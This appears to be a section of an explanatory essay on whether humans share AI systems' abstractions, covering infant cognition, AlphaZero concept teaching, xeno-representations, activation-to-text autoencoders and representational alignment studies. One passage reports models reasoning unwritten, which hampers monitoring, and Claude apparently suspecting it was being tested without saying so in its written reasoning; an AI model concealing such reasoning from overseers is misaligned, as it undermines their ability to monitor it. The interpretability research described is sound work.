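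If infants acquire their preference in this way, the bias comes partly from what they observe, and a machine can acquire it without having anything like a brain. It would also come partly from how human eyes mature, which is a fact about people and not about the objects they see. The bias is a good one because an object's outline usually survives changes of light and distance better than its surface detail does.

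### What people expect of objects and motion

Infants also seem to have expectations about how objects behave. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a box it had hidden. They looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the space where the box stood than when it stopped at the box. This suggests they expected the box to go on existing and to be solid.

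Karen Wynn tested expectations about number in *Addition and subtraction by human infants* (1992). Five-month-olds saw one doll, then a screen that hid it, then a hand that put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer at one doll than at two. Other laboratories got mixed results, but a 2017 review that combined 26 groups (550 infants) found a modest and reliable effect. Psychologists still disagree about whether the infants add numbers or simply keep track of each doll.

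Newly hatched chicks have similar abilities. In *Arithmetic in newborn chicks* (2009), Rosa Rugani and colleagues raised chicks with a few small objects, which the chicks became attached to. At three or four days old, the chicks watched the objects disappear behind two screens and tended to go to the screen that hid more of them. They did so even after an experimenter moved some objects from one screen to the other. People and chickens may have inherited this ability from a common ancestor, so it isn't clear evidence of convergence. But their last common ancestor lived over 300 million years ago, and the ability is unlikely to have lasted in such different animals unless it suited the world they share.

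People's expectations about motion are less reliable. Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a ball that shoots out of a curved tube lying flat. The ball goes straight, because nothing pushes it sideways once it has left the tube. Many students, including some who had studied physics, drew a path that kept curving. In later interviews, people often said that the tube gives the ball a kind of internal force that gradually runs out, an idea much like the "impetus" of medieval physics.

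The error doesn't affect everything people know about motion. In a 1986 study by Mary Kaiser, John Jonides and Joanne Alexander, people did better on a question about water coming out of a curved hose, which they had seen, than on one about a ball in a tube. They didn't extend their correct expectation about the familiar case to the unfamiliar one.

Some of the mistaken ideas also fit everyday observations well. On Earth, a box stops soon after we stop pushing it. This fits both the rule that things need a push to keep moving and the rule that things keep moving unless friction or something else slows them. Aristotle chose the first rule, and nearly two thousand years passed before Galileo and Newton established the second, which also works for planets. The human bias suited the observations people had, but it delayed their discovery of the more general abstraction.

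### Whether education replaces a poor bias

A poor bias doesn't stop people from learning an abstraction when someone shows it to them, since anyone who has passed a physics course has learned Newton's rule. But they may also keep the old idea. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 university students to judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as they could. Intuition and science agree on some of these, such as "the Moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on others, such as "the Earth revolves around the Sun". The students were slower and less accurate where intuition and science disagree, even on facts they had known since childhood.

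Geneviève Allaire-Duquette and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 25 scientists with doctorates in physics while scanning their brains. The physicists, too, were slower and less accurate when judging naive ideas than comparable statements. Regions at the front of the brain that help people hold back a first response were also more active. Those regions do many other things, so the scans are weak evidence that the physicists were suppressing an old belief. The delays and mistakes are stronger evidence that the old ideas remained.

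Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty had found more direct evidence of this in *Impetus beliefs as default heuristics* (2001). Physics experts and novices watched an object move and vanish, then judged where it had vanished. People tend to remember such objects as slightly further along than they were, and the size of the error reflects how they expect the motion to continue. For rising objects, both groups' errors suggested that they expected large objects to slow down faster than small ones, as the impetus idea predicts and Newton's laws do not. The experts relied on impetus only when they had no time to reason, and otherwise gave the Newtonian answer.

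Education therefore seems to add a better abstraction without removing the old one. This is enough for most scientific purposes, because a physicist can write down the equations and follow them even where they conflict with intuition. Students learn to make accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, for example, even though it contradicts nearly everything infants expect of objects. But they have to know that their intuitions are unreliable there, and they need time to work without them. Someone who has to judge an unfamiliar concept quickly may have neither that knowledge nor the time.

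## Whether people can learn concepts found by more capable systems

People learn Newton's rule from other people, whose minds work much like their own. A concept that an AI system found by itself is a harder case, because perhaps no human has ever held it. Teaching people such concepts is the most direct test of the third way to qualify, which is being able to learn an abstraction when shown it.

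### What a pass or a failure would look like

One could test Harwood's view by having a machine label examples of a concept and asking people to label new ones. People might improve through practice alone, so a clear pass would require a comparison group. Both groups would start out unable to apply the concept. One would study examples of it while the other spent the same time on unrelated examples from the same domain. If only the first group could then apply the concept to new cases without the machine's help, people would have learned it.

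It is harder to show that people cannot learn a concept, because they can fail for reasons unrelated to their minds. The lesson may be bad, like explaining snow to a newcomer with a table of crystal angles. Or the concept may be a quirk of one network, like much of what vision networks ignore in Feather and colleagues' metamers, in which case the natural abstraction hypothesis does not predict that people would learn it. To rule out both explanations, an experimenter would have to find the same concept in several systems of different designs and show that a differently built machine can learn it from the same lessons. People would then have to keep failing after long instruction in several teaching styles.

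### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger at chess than any person by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that top players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

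AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of such lists. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and settles on one. Let z⁺ be the activations at some point along the continuation it preferred, and z⁻ those at the same point along one it rejected. The researchers searched for a list of weights v such that

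v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

for each pair, while keeping most of the weights at zero so that the concept stayed simple. They concentrated on positions in which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these probably call for an idea that isn't obvious. Positions with a high score v · z then served as examples of the concept.

A search like this produces many candidates, some of which may be artifacts of the positions used. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only those that passed two filters.

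To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the concept's example positions. They trained this student to imitate the full AlphaZero on some of the examples and tested it on others. A concept passed if the student improved more than it did after training on unrelated positions, and nearly 98% of candidates failed.

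To test for novelty, they collected activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games against itself, and found the directions that best summarised each set. A concept counted as novel if they could rebuild its direction v more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. This removed about a quarter of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 20 of every 1,000 they started with.

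The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words. The share of puzzles on which they found AlphaZero's move rose from 24% to 46% on average. For the individual players, it rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

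The average gain is large for players who had spent most of their lives studying chess. But each test had only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was one extra puzzle solved. The study also had no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might simply have learned to consider stranger moves, which would help with many puzzles whatever concept they were based on. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

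The teachability filter also limits the result, because it removed every concept that a student network closely related to AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never faced the hardest ones. Their success shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not what share. The 98% failure rate doesn't show the share either, because the student was a neural network and many of the rejected candidates may not have been concepts. To estimate that share, researchers would have to try to teach people a random sample of the concepts AlphaZero demonstrably uses, including those the student failed to learn.

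Chess is also a favourable test case, because grandmasters already have thousands of concepts to build on and AlphaZero's ideas are about the same game. A beginner given the same puzzles would probably learn nothing from them.

### Lessons from other games

Go players have been learning from programs for much longer and less formally. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after programs overtook people in 2016. The professionals also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be good. This evidence comes from a whole profession rather than four volunteers, but players can copy the openings a program often plays without knowing why they work,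 and the study can't fully separate copying from understanding.

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which people solved a problem after watching earlier players. In some groups, the earliest players included machines. People learned the machines' strategy from one another and kept using it after the machines had left. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that this happens if a strategy is hard for people to find, clearly better than theirs, and learnable. Learnability here plays the same role as the teachability filter. The experiment shows that people can learn a strategy they seldom find unaided, but it doesn't show how many machine discoveries are learnable.

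### Machine-found mathematics

Mathematics offers a different kind of test, because a person can check a proof completely and still have little idea why the result is true. Matrix multiplication is an example. The usual way to multiply two 2-by-2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. When his method is applied repeatedly to blocks within larger n-by-n tables, the work grows as n^2.81 instead of n³. Anyone who can multiply out brackets can confirm that his seven products give the right answer, but the choice of products seemed arbitrary. In *Designing Strassen's algorithm* (2017), Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore derived them in a few lines from the symmetry of an equilateral triangle.

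In October 2026, OpenAI published a much faster method for multiplying n × n matrices, which its AI had found. The work it requires grows as about n^2.25. In November, a second AI-generated proof showed that no method can do better. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), outside researchers have re-proved the faster method, and the proof checker Lean has confirmed the exponent.

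A formal check and a re-proof by specialists are different kinds of evidence about human understanding. Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones even if no person has read it. Someone who re-proves a result has to decide which steps matter and how they fit together, which is hard without grasping the main idea, though they may have had help from an AI system. Some specialists therefore probably understand why the faster method works. The formal check of the lower bound is not evidence that anyone understands why it holds. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so they would learn a great deal from an explanation of why it is 9/4.

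STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now checks authors' understanding separately from their written papers. Its committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must now include a video in which an author explains the work. A stricter test would ask the author to adapt the proof to a neighbouring problem, or to say which step fails when an assumption is dropped.

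Even a mathematician who passed such a test might not have learned a new concept, because a surprising proof can use only familiar definitions. The systems that write these proofs also learned mathematics from human writing and had to produce arguments that people could follow or proof checkers could verify. AlphaZero did neither, so its concepts are better evidence about unfamiliar minds, even though chess is a much smaller subject than mathematics.

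### The argument that models have concepts without human counterparts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) suggests that language models may use distinctions that match no human concept. The paper defines M as the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H as the subset that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. It calls the rest, X = M \ H, "xeno-representations".

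They distinguish this from the more familiar idea that a machine might propose research that scientists were unlikely to think of. Scientists can understand such a proposal once they read it, whereas a xeno-representation might have no adequate explanation in human terms. Two separately trained models might share a xeno-representation, in which case machines would have converged on an abstraction that people do not share.

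Pierucci and colleagues support the suggestion with a counting argument. Let Z be the set of possible internal states of a network. Each subset of Z corresponds to a property, such as representing Paris, that the states in the subset have and all other states lack. Human descriptions are finite strings of symbols, and a numbered list can include all such strings. If Z is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can include all its subsets, so some properties have no description.

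Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite and every property can in principle be described, if only by listing the states that have it. But with N states there are 2^N properties, far more than there are short descriptions, so most properties can only be described at length.

This is correct, but it applies to almost anything. Ten light switches have 1,024 possible settings, and therefore 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10^200 strings of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one property in 10^108 can have a description that short. This doesn't show that light switches have alien concepts, because nothing in the switches uses those properties.

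The infinite version is even less relevant to trained networks. A network's program and weights fit in a file, and that file is a finite description of every distinction the network computes, so no real network could use a property that has no finite description. At most, the argument shows that some of a network's distinctions might take an enormously long description, like the abstractions too large for a brain. Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting can't settle what models do, and they call the existence of xeno-representations an empirical question.

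Their better argument is that most methods start with a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and then search the network for it, so researchers will keep finding familiar concepts even if a network contains many others. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe has shown no sign of alien life, and suggest that researchers have mostly looked in the wrong places.

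Some evidence from chess fits this. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. A simpler possible explanation is that a network about to output a move no longer needs to track who controls the centre.

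In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports on months of work at the interpretability company Goodfire on individual neurons, the basic units of a network. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network made sense to researchers. In networks with the same size and training data but ordinary improvements in design, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

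If that is right, familiar concepts don't turn up only because people search for them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises some of Goodfire's evidence for language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons appear to do one job in one kind of context. The post also stresses that people want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in situations unlike their training data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. Even if people can understand most neurons one at a time, unfamiliar concepts could still be spread across many of them.

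### Locating a representation and understanding it

Researchers can identify a pattern of activity in a network without knowing what it means. They can show that it recurs in certain contexts, measure its strength, and show that removing it changes the network's behaviour in a predictable way. Pierucci and colleagues call this experimental identification and distinguish it from interpretation, which means saying what the pattern represents. Similarly, biologists have described the rhythm, tempo and ornamentation of sperm whales' clicks in detail, but don't know what much of the clicking communicates.

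An engineer can locate a pattern in a system without understanding it, just as Wentworth's pointer can refer to a genome that nobody has read. The engineer could use the pattern to switch a behaviour off, but couldn't predict from it what the system would do in a new situation.

Pierucci and colleagues propose to look for xeno-representations among patterns that researchers can locate reliably, that affect behaviour, and for which every attempt at a stable description in words fails. Such a pattern would be worth studying, but it might just be one that nobody has understood yet. For years, the honeybee dance would have met these tests. The formal definition of X has a similar problem, because it excludes distinctions that people can relate to concepts "available to human interpreters", and the set of available concepts changes as people learn. AlphaZero's ideas could have counted as xeno-representations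 before a grandmaster's lesson and stopped counting after it. To establish the stronger claim that people are incapable of having a concept, researchers would also have to try to teach it. They would then have to show that no lesson could work, which is also the difficulty with establishing cognitive closure.

### How much survives translation into words

One way to estimate how much of a model's activity fits human language is to translate it into text and back. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this at Anthropic with two copies of a language model. One copy receives the activations from a middle or late layer and writes a short description. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which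 the researchers measure as

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. The trained pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, so the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information, not a private code the copies had developed. Editing a description could also change what the model did. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted the difference between the two descriptions into activations, and added these to the model's own. The model changed its rhyme about half of the time.

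Some of the missing 20–40% may be noise or detail that doesn't fit in a short description, and the score was still rising with further training, so the gap isn't a measure of alien concepts. Such concepts could also matter more than the percentage suggests, because a distinction that accounts for a tiny part of the variation in activity could still decide what the model does. The descriptions often included false claims, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentioned, and these became no rarer as the reconstruction improved. Broad claims about a text's theme were more reliable than specific ones.

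The score also measures what another copy of the model can recover from the description, not what a person can. A person might miss much of what the same words convey to the model, just as AlphaZero's student was more like its teacher than a grandmaster is. To measure human understanding, researchers would have to ask people to predict the model's behaviour in new situations with and without the descriptions.

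Another tool, the Jacobian lens, finds internal activity that makes particular words more likely later in the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. Because the lens represents what it finds as words, it is poorly suited to finding concepts that have no names.

Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This makes models harder to monitor, but it is little evidence that they have concepts people can't learn, because an unwritten thought can still be easy to put into words. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested when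 its written reasoning didn't mention this, and anyone can understand that suspicion.

Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 also explains why his team at Anthropic no longer concentrates on a complete account of how models work. Such an account has proved difficult, while translation into text works well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring, though not reliably enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams have good practical reasons, but only a nearly complete account could show whether the untranslated part of a model contains concepts that people lack, and whether anyone could teach those concepts.

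## What measured agreement between people and AI models shows

Experiments that teach people a machine's concepts have had few participants, but there is much more evidence about whether learners organise things in the same way without being taught to. Researchers call this similarity representational alignment, which is separate from whether an AI system's goals match human wishes. If people and neural networks organise things in much the same way, that looks like good evidence that humans are among the learners the natural abstraction hypothesis covers, though its strength depends on what the similarity scores measure and why the learners agree.

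### Comparing neighbours

A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers. Two networks' lists may have different lengths, and the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore check whether pictures or sentences that get similar lists in one network also get similar lists in the other.

Suppose we have six pictures with captions: a Fiat from the front, a Volvo from the side, a spaniel lying down, a greyhound running, an oak in summer and a pine in snow. An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each item, we find the other item whose list is closest in each network. The score is the fraction of items for which both networks give the same neighbour. If both match car with car, dog with dog and tree with tree, the score is 1. If the language model instead puts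 the pine closest to the Volvo, perhaps because both are associated with Sweden, the score drops to 5/6. Choosing neighbours at random would give an average score of 1/5.

With more items, researchers usually compare several neighbours at once. Let N_A(i) and N_B(i) be the k items closest to item i in networks A and B. Then

score = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarity of every pair of items instead of only the closest ones.

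### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and text are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner can infer that world from either.

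Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that the networks able to do more tasks were more alike. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks. The highest score was 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

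They suggest three causes of convergence, which correspond fairly well to the scope conditions:

| Proposed cause | How it would make learners agree | Related scope condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many tasks | Each task and each piece of data rules out some representations, so few remain that suit them all | Observations, together with Wentworth's requirement of general capability |
| Large capacity | A larger network is more likely to find the best representation | Enough computation and memory |
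| A bias to simplicity | Of the many representations that fit, networks tend to find a simple one | Inductive bias |

People have many tasks and large brains, so they seem to meet the first two conditions. But the argument from capacity assumes that a single best representation exists, which is much of what the rival views dispute. It also sets no upper limit on capacity, but a learner with enough capacity may not need summaries. The simplicity condition is the most doubtful for people, because what is simple for a network may not be simple for a brain, just as "green" is simpler than "grue" only in some languages.

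Huh and colleagues also prove that some learners converge in an idealised world. Their learners see pairs of observations and must judge whether the two occurred close together. The best representation then makes the similarity of observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event in the world produces its own distinct picture and its own distinct caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. Learners that have only one or the other therefore end up with the same similarities. Harwood's black-and-white camera breaks the assumption, and so do most captions, which could describe many different scenes.

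### Scores that rise with network size

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers compute the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can look more alike even when they have nothing in common.

Larger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and long random lists are all about equally far apart. In two networks with such lists, every item is similar to itself and about equally unlike everything else, and this shared pattern raises their CKA score. Larger networks also tend to have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 pairs, so the best pair may match well by luck.

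Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and repeating the whole calculation many times. Let c be a score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. A real score s then becomes

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. If shuffled captions give c = 0.2, for example, a score of 0.3 shrinks to 0.125.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image networks and language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia items as before. The correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as networks improve, the networks become more alike in which things they place close together, but not in the distances between those things. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

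*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each network, the researchers joined all 1,024 items into a single tree, using links with the smallest possible total length, and then counted the links that two networks had in common. This count also rose with the networks' capability, and across the 204 pairs it closely followed the nearest-neighbour score (a rank correlation of 0.968). The close match is partly expected, because such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour.

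You and colleagues then required the networks to agree about distances too. After putting the distances on a common scale, they counted each shared neighbour or link as

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ is stricter. A link that is 10% longer in one network counts for 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. At those two settings, the neighbour score fell to 39% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree score to 35% and 5.5%. A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that they also rose less with capability.

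The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't require learners to agree on the distances between things. Two people can share the concept of a dog even if one thinks dogs are much more like wolves than the other does. Agreement about which things are neighbours matters more, because a learner that groups spaniels with trees probably doesn't have our concept of a dog.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

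In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very near. We can see why this matters by adding six pictures to the earlier example: a Fiat from the side, a Volvo from the front, a spaniel running, a greyhound lying down, an oak in snow and a pine in summer. The image network may now match the two cars seen from the front, while the language model matches the two Fiats. If they also differ like this on the dogs and trees, the score for the single nearest neighbour falls from 1 to 0. The networks are the same as before, but the larger collection tests finer distinctions. If we compare the three nearest neighbours instead, both networks choose the other three cars for each car, and likewise for the dogs and trees, so the score is 1 again.

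Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) did this with real data in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They used 1,024 Wikipedia items but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. The score for an image network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. The lower scores are tiny, though still far above chance. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the fall by itself.

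When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours to a hundredth of the collection, the agreement between text and images hardly changed as the collection grew. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about a hundredth, so the 2024 result mostly reflected agreement about broad categories. In a collection of a million, the rise in agreement with language ability disappeared when they used ten neighbours and returned when they used a hundredth of the collection. Recent language models also departed from the original trend. Their agreement with an image network levelled off as their scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rose.

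Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which might explain the disagreement about details. Koepke and colleagues tested this by giving ImageNet photographs captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to about 100–250 words. On a measure that compares the full ranking of similarities, language models and image networks then reached 51–58% of the agreement between two image networks. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, they reached 77–85%, so the two kinds of model share a good deal of finer structure.

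So the evidence that text and images lead to the same broad categories still holds, but the evidence for a single detailed model of reality is weak. The natural abstraction hypothesis needs more than broad categories to cover a concept like "spaniel". But disagreement about neighbours doesn't show that either network lacks the finer concepts. In the example, both networks might represent makes of car and viewpoints, and differ only in which they give more weight.

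### Agreement among learners that know little

Usama and Chang (May 2026) found in *Convergence Without Understanding* that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, the opposite of what we should see if learning brings networks closer to one model of reality. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to untrained versions with random settings. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones. The nearest-neighbour score was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

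Usama and Chang did not correct their scores for network size, but this can't explain the neighbour scores, which would be below 0.01 by chance at any size. They attribute the similarity to the networks' common design. The common input probably matters too, since even a network with random settings may represent two questions similarly if their wording is nearly the same. Shuffling the items would not remove this agreement, because it is a real relationship between the networks, though not a learned one. It is less of a problem when comparing a network given pictures with one given captions, because their inputs are quite different.

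Usama and Chang also found that trained models were more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics showed the reverse, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that a mathematics problem has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas many methods lead to the right answer to a question about everyday life. This is close to the first of the Platonic causes, which predicts convergence only where few good solutions exist.

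Models of matter provide a clearer case. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of symbols, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. Some pairs of models of different kinds agreed more closely than any pair of a language model and an image network in the 2024 study.

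On materials like those in their training data, the models became more like the best one as they got better at predicting energies, while the weak models differed from one another. One family of models was accurate on small molecules but unlike the other good models. Another family did much better on a wider range of chemistry, so Edamadaka and colleagues think the first had learned a narrow solution that doesn't generalize. We would expect this from Wentworth's requirement of general capability. The explanation isn't circular, because the wider test measures capability separately from agreement.

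On large molecules unlike any in their training data, nearly all the models did badly and represented the molecules in much the same uninformative way. High agreement can therefore mean that learners have found the same structure or that they have all missed it. To tell which, researchers must also check how well the learners predict.

### Same neighbours, different concepts

Even between two successful learners, a perfect score doesn't guarantee shared concepts. Suppose one learner tracks a gear's speed ω and temperature T, in suitable units, while another tracks

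(ω + T)/√2 and (ω − T)/√2

The second learner's pair of numbers is a rotation of the first's. Rotation doesn't change the distance between any two gears, so each gear has the same neighbours for both learners, and the learners score 1. Yet the second learner has no separate concept of speed or of temperature. Neighbour scores therefore can't test Chan and colleagues' claim that learners settle on a discrete set of concepts and avoid the mixtures.

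*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. If so, researchers can translate between them easily, but one model's basic features could still be mixtures of the other's.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer some evidence against such mixing. They describe each item by a few attributes extracted automatically from a network. An apple might be a fruit, round and red. Networks often agreed more closely when compared using these attributes than using their original lists of numbers. A rotation would usually turn a few strong attributes into many weak ones, so the result suggests that networks share some of the attributes themselves. Matching the attributes one by one would test this more directly.

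A philosophical objection applies even then. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) point out that a pattern of activity can correlate with many things. Suppose a pattern appears when a network receives a picture of a dog, and also when it receives a picture of a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent anything with a certain outline and always be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If a second network has the same pattern in the same cases, we still don't know which description fits either network. Landau and Keren argue that researchers also have to find out what the rest of the network does with the pattern. Showing that a network has the human concept of a dog would require this too.

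### Agreement between human brains

None of these comparisons includes a person. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs. For each person, they trained a separate program to turn the scans into lists of numbers, so that seeing the same photograph again gave a similar list. They then looked for a rotation that would turn one person's lists into another's. Only one of the two people had seen each photograph used in this step, so the method had no matching pairs to work from and had to match the overall arrangement of the lists.

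The test used 515 other photographs that all eight people had seen. Given one person's response to a photograph, the method ranked another person's 515 responses by how well they matched it. The response to the same photograph had an average rank of 2.11, compared with 258 expected by chance, and ranked first 82% of the time.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also tried to predict the brain responses from four neural networks, this time using matched pairs of photographs and scans. The best network put the right response first 51% of the time, with an average rank of 5.86. When they restricted the method to something close to a rotation, the best result fell to 29%, with an average rank of 13.33. People were therefore more like one another than like any of these networks, even though the test was easier for the networks.

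This is good evidence that people share an arrangement of visual responses, and that image networks share part of it. Some of the agreement between people may come from the programs that processed their scans, which all had the same design. More of it presumably comes from shared biology, just as many animals have hooves because they inherited them from one ancestor. Visual areas of the brain may also agree with a network partly because both simply pass on features of the photograph.

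A network can also get better at its task without becoming more like a person. Bosch and colleagues cite evidence of this from brain scans, and larger language models can likewise be worse than smaller ones at predicting human reading times. This is a problem for the Platonic hypothesis if networks are supposed to converge on something close to the brain.

### What other species suggest

Bosch and colleagues offer a different explanation of why brains and networks agree. Their Umwelt Representation Hypothesis is named after the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world an animal can sense and act on. They say an animal's Umwelt also depends on its needs, body and energy supply. On their view, learners share representations to the extent that their Umwelts overlap, so agreement doesn't require a single best model of reality.

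Bosch and colleagues base their case partly on differences between species. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but they can't see red. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three for colour. Bogong moths have neurons that act as a star compass, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. The researchers argue that such useful differences don't look like random errors in animals converging on the same representation. Species that evolved in overlapping surroundings still differ, and how closely two species are related helps to predict how similar their patterns of brain activity are.

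Better representations also require more resources. People would need a brain roughly ten times as large to see everything as sharply as they see the centre of their view. An animal that hunts by sight may need sharp vision, but one that has to escape from a predator may do better with a fast system that uses few resources to detect a large approaching blur.

Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. They think it plausible that all animals represent solid objects that block their way, because sight, touch, whiskers and echoes can all reveal such objects. But they expect these cases to be limited. They lean towards the view that even a bee with far more brain capacity and data would not have human representations, because it would still have a bee's body, senses and needs.

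This is a prediction, not a finding, and Wentworth could accept much of it, because a bee with only a larger brain would still lead a life that doesn't reward general capability. The two sides would disagree about a bee that had to handle as wide a range of tasks as people do. Even if that bee organised the world differently from us, it might still be able to learn our concepts, as people learned what bees' dances mean.

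Huh and colleagues anticipated the main objection, and their answer is probably the best available to defenders of convergence. They say that how far two learners can agree is limited by the information their inputs share and by each learner's capacity. They also restrict their argument to learners that must perform well at many tasks, since a specialist may do better with a shortcut. A bee has different inputs, a small brain and a narrow range of tasks, so its differences from us are not evidence against their argument.

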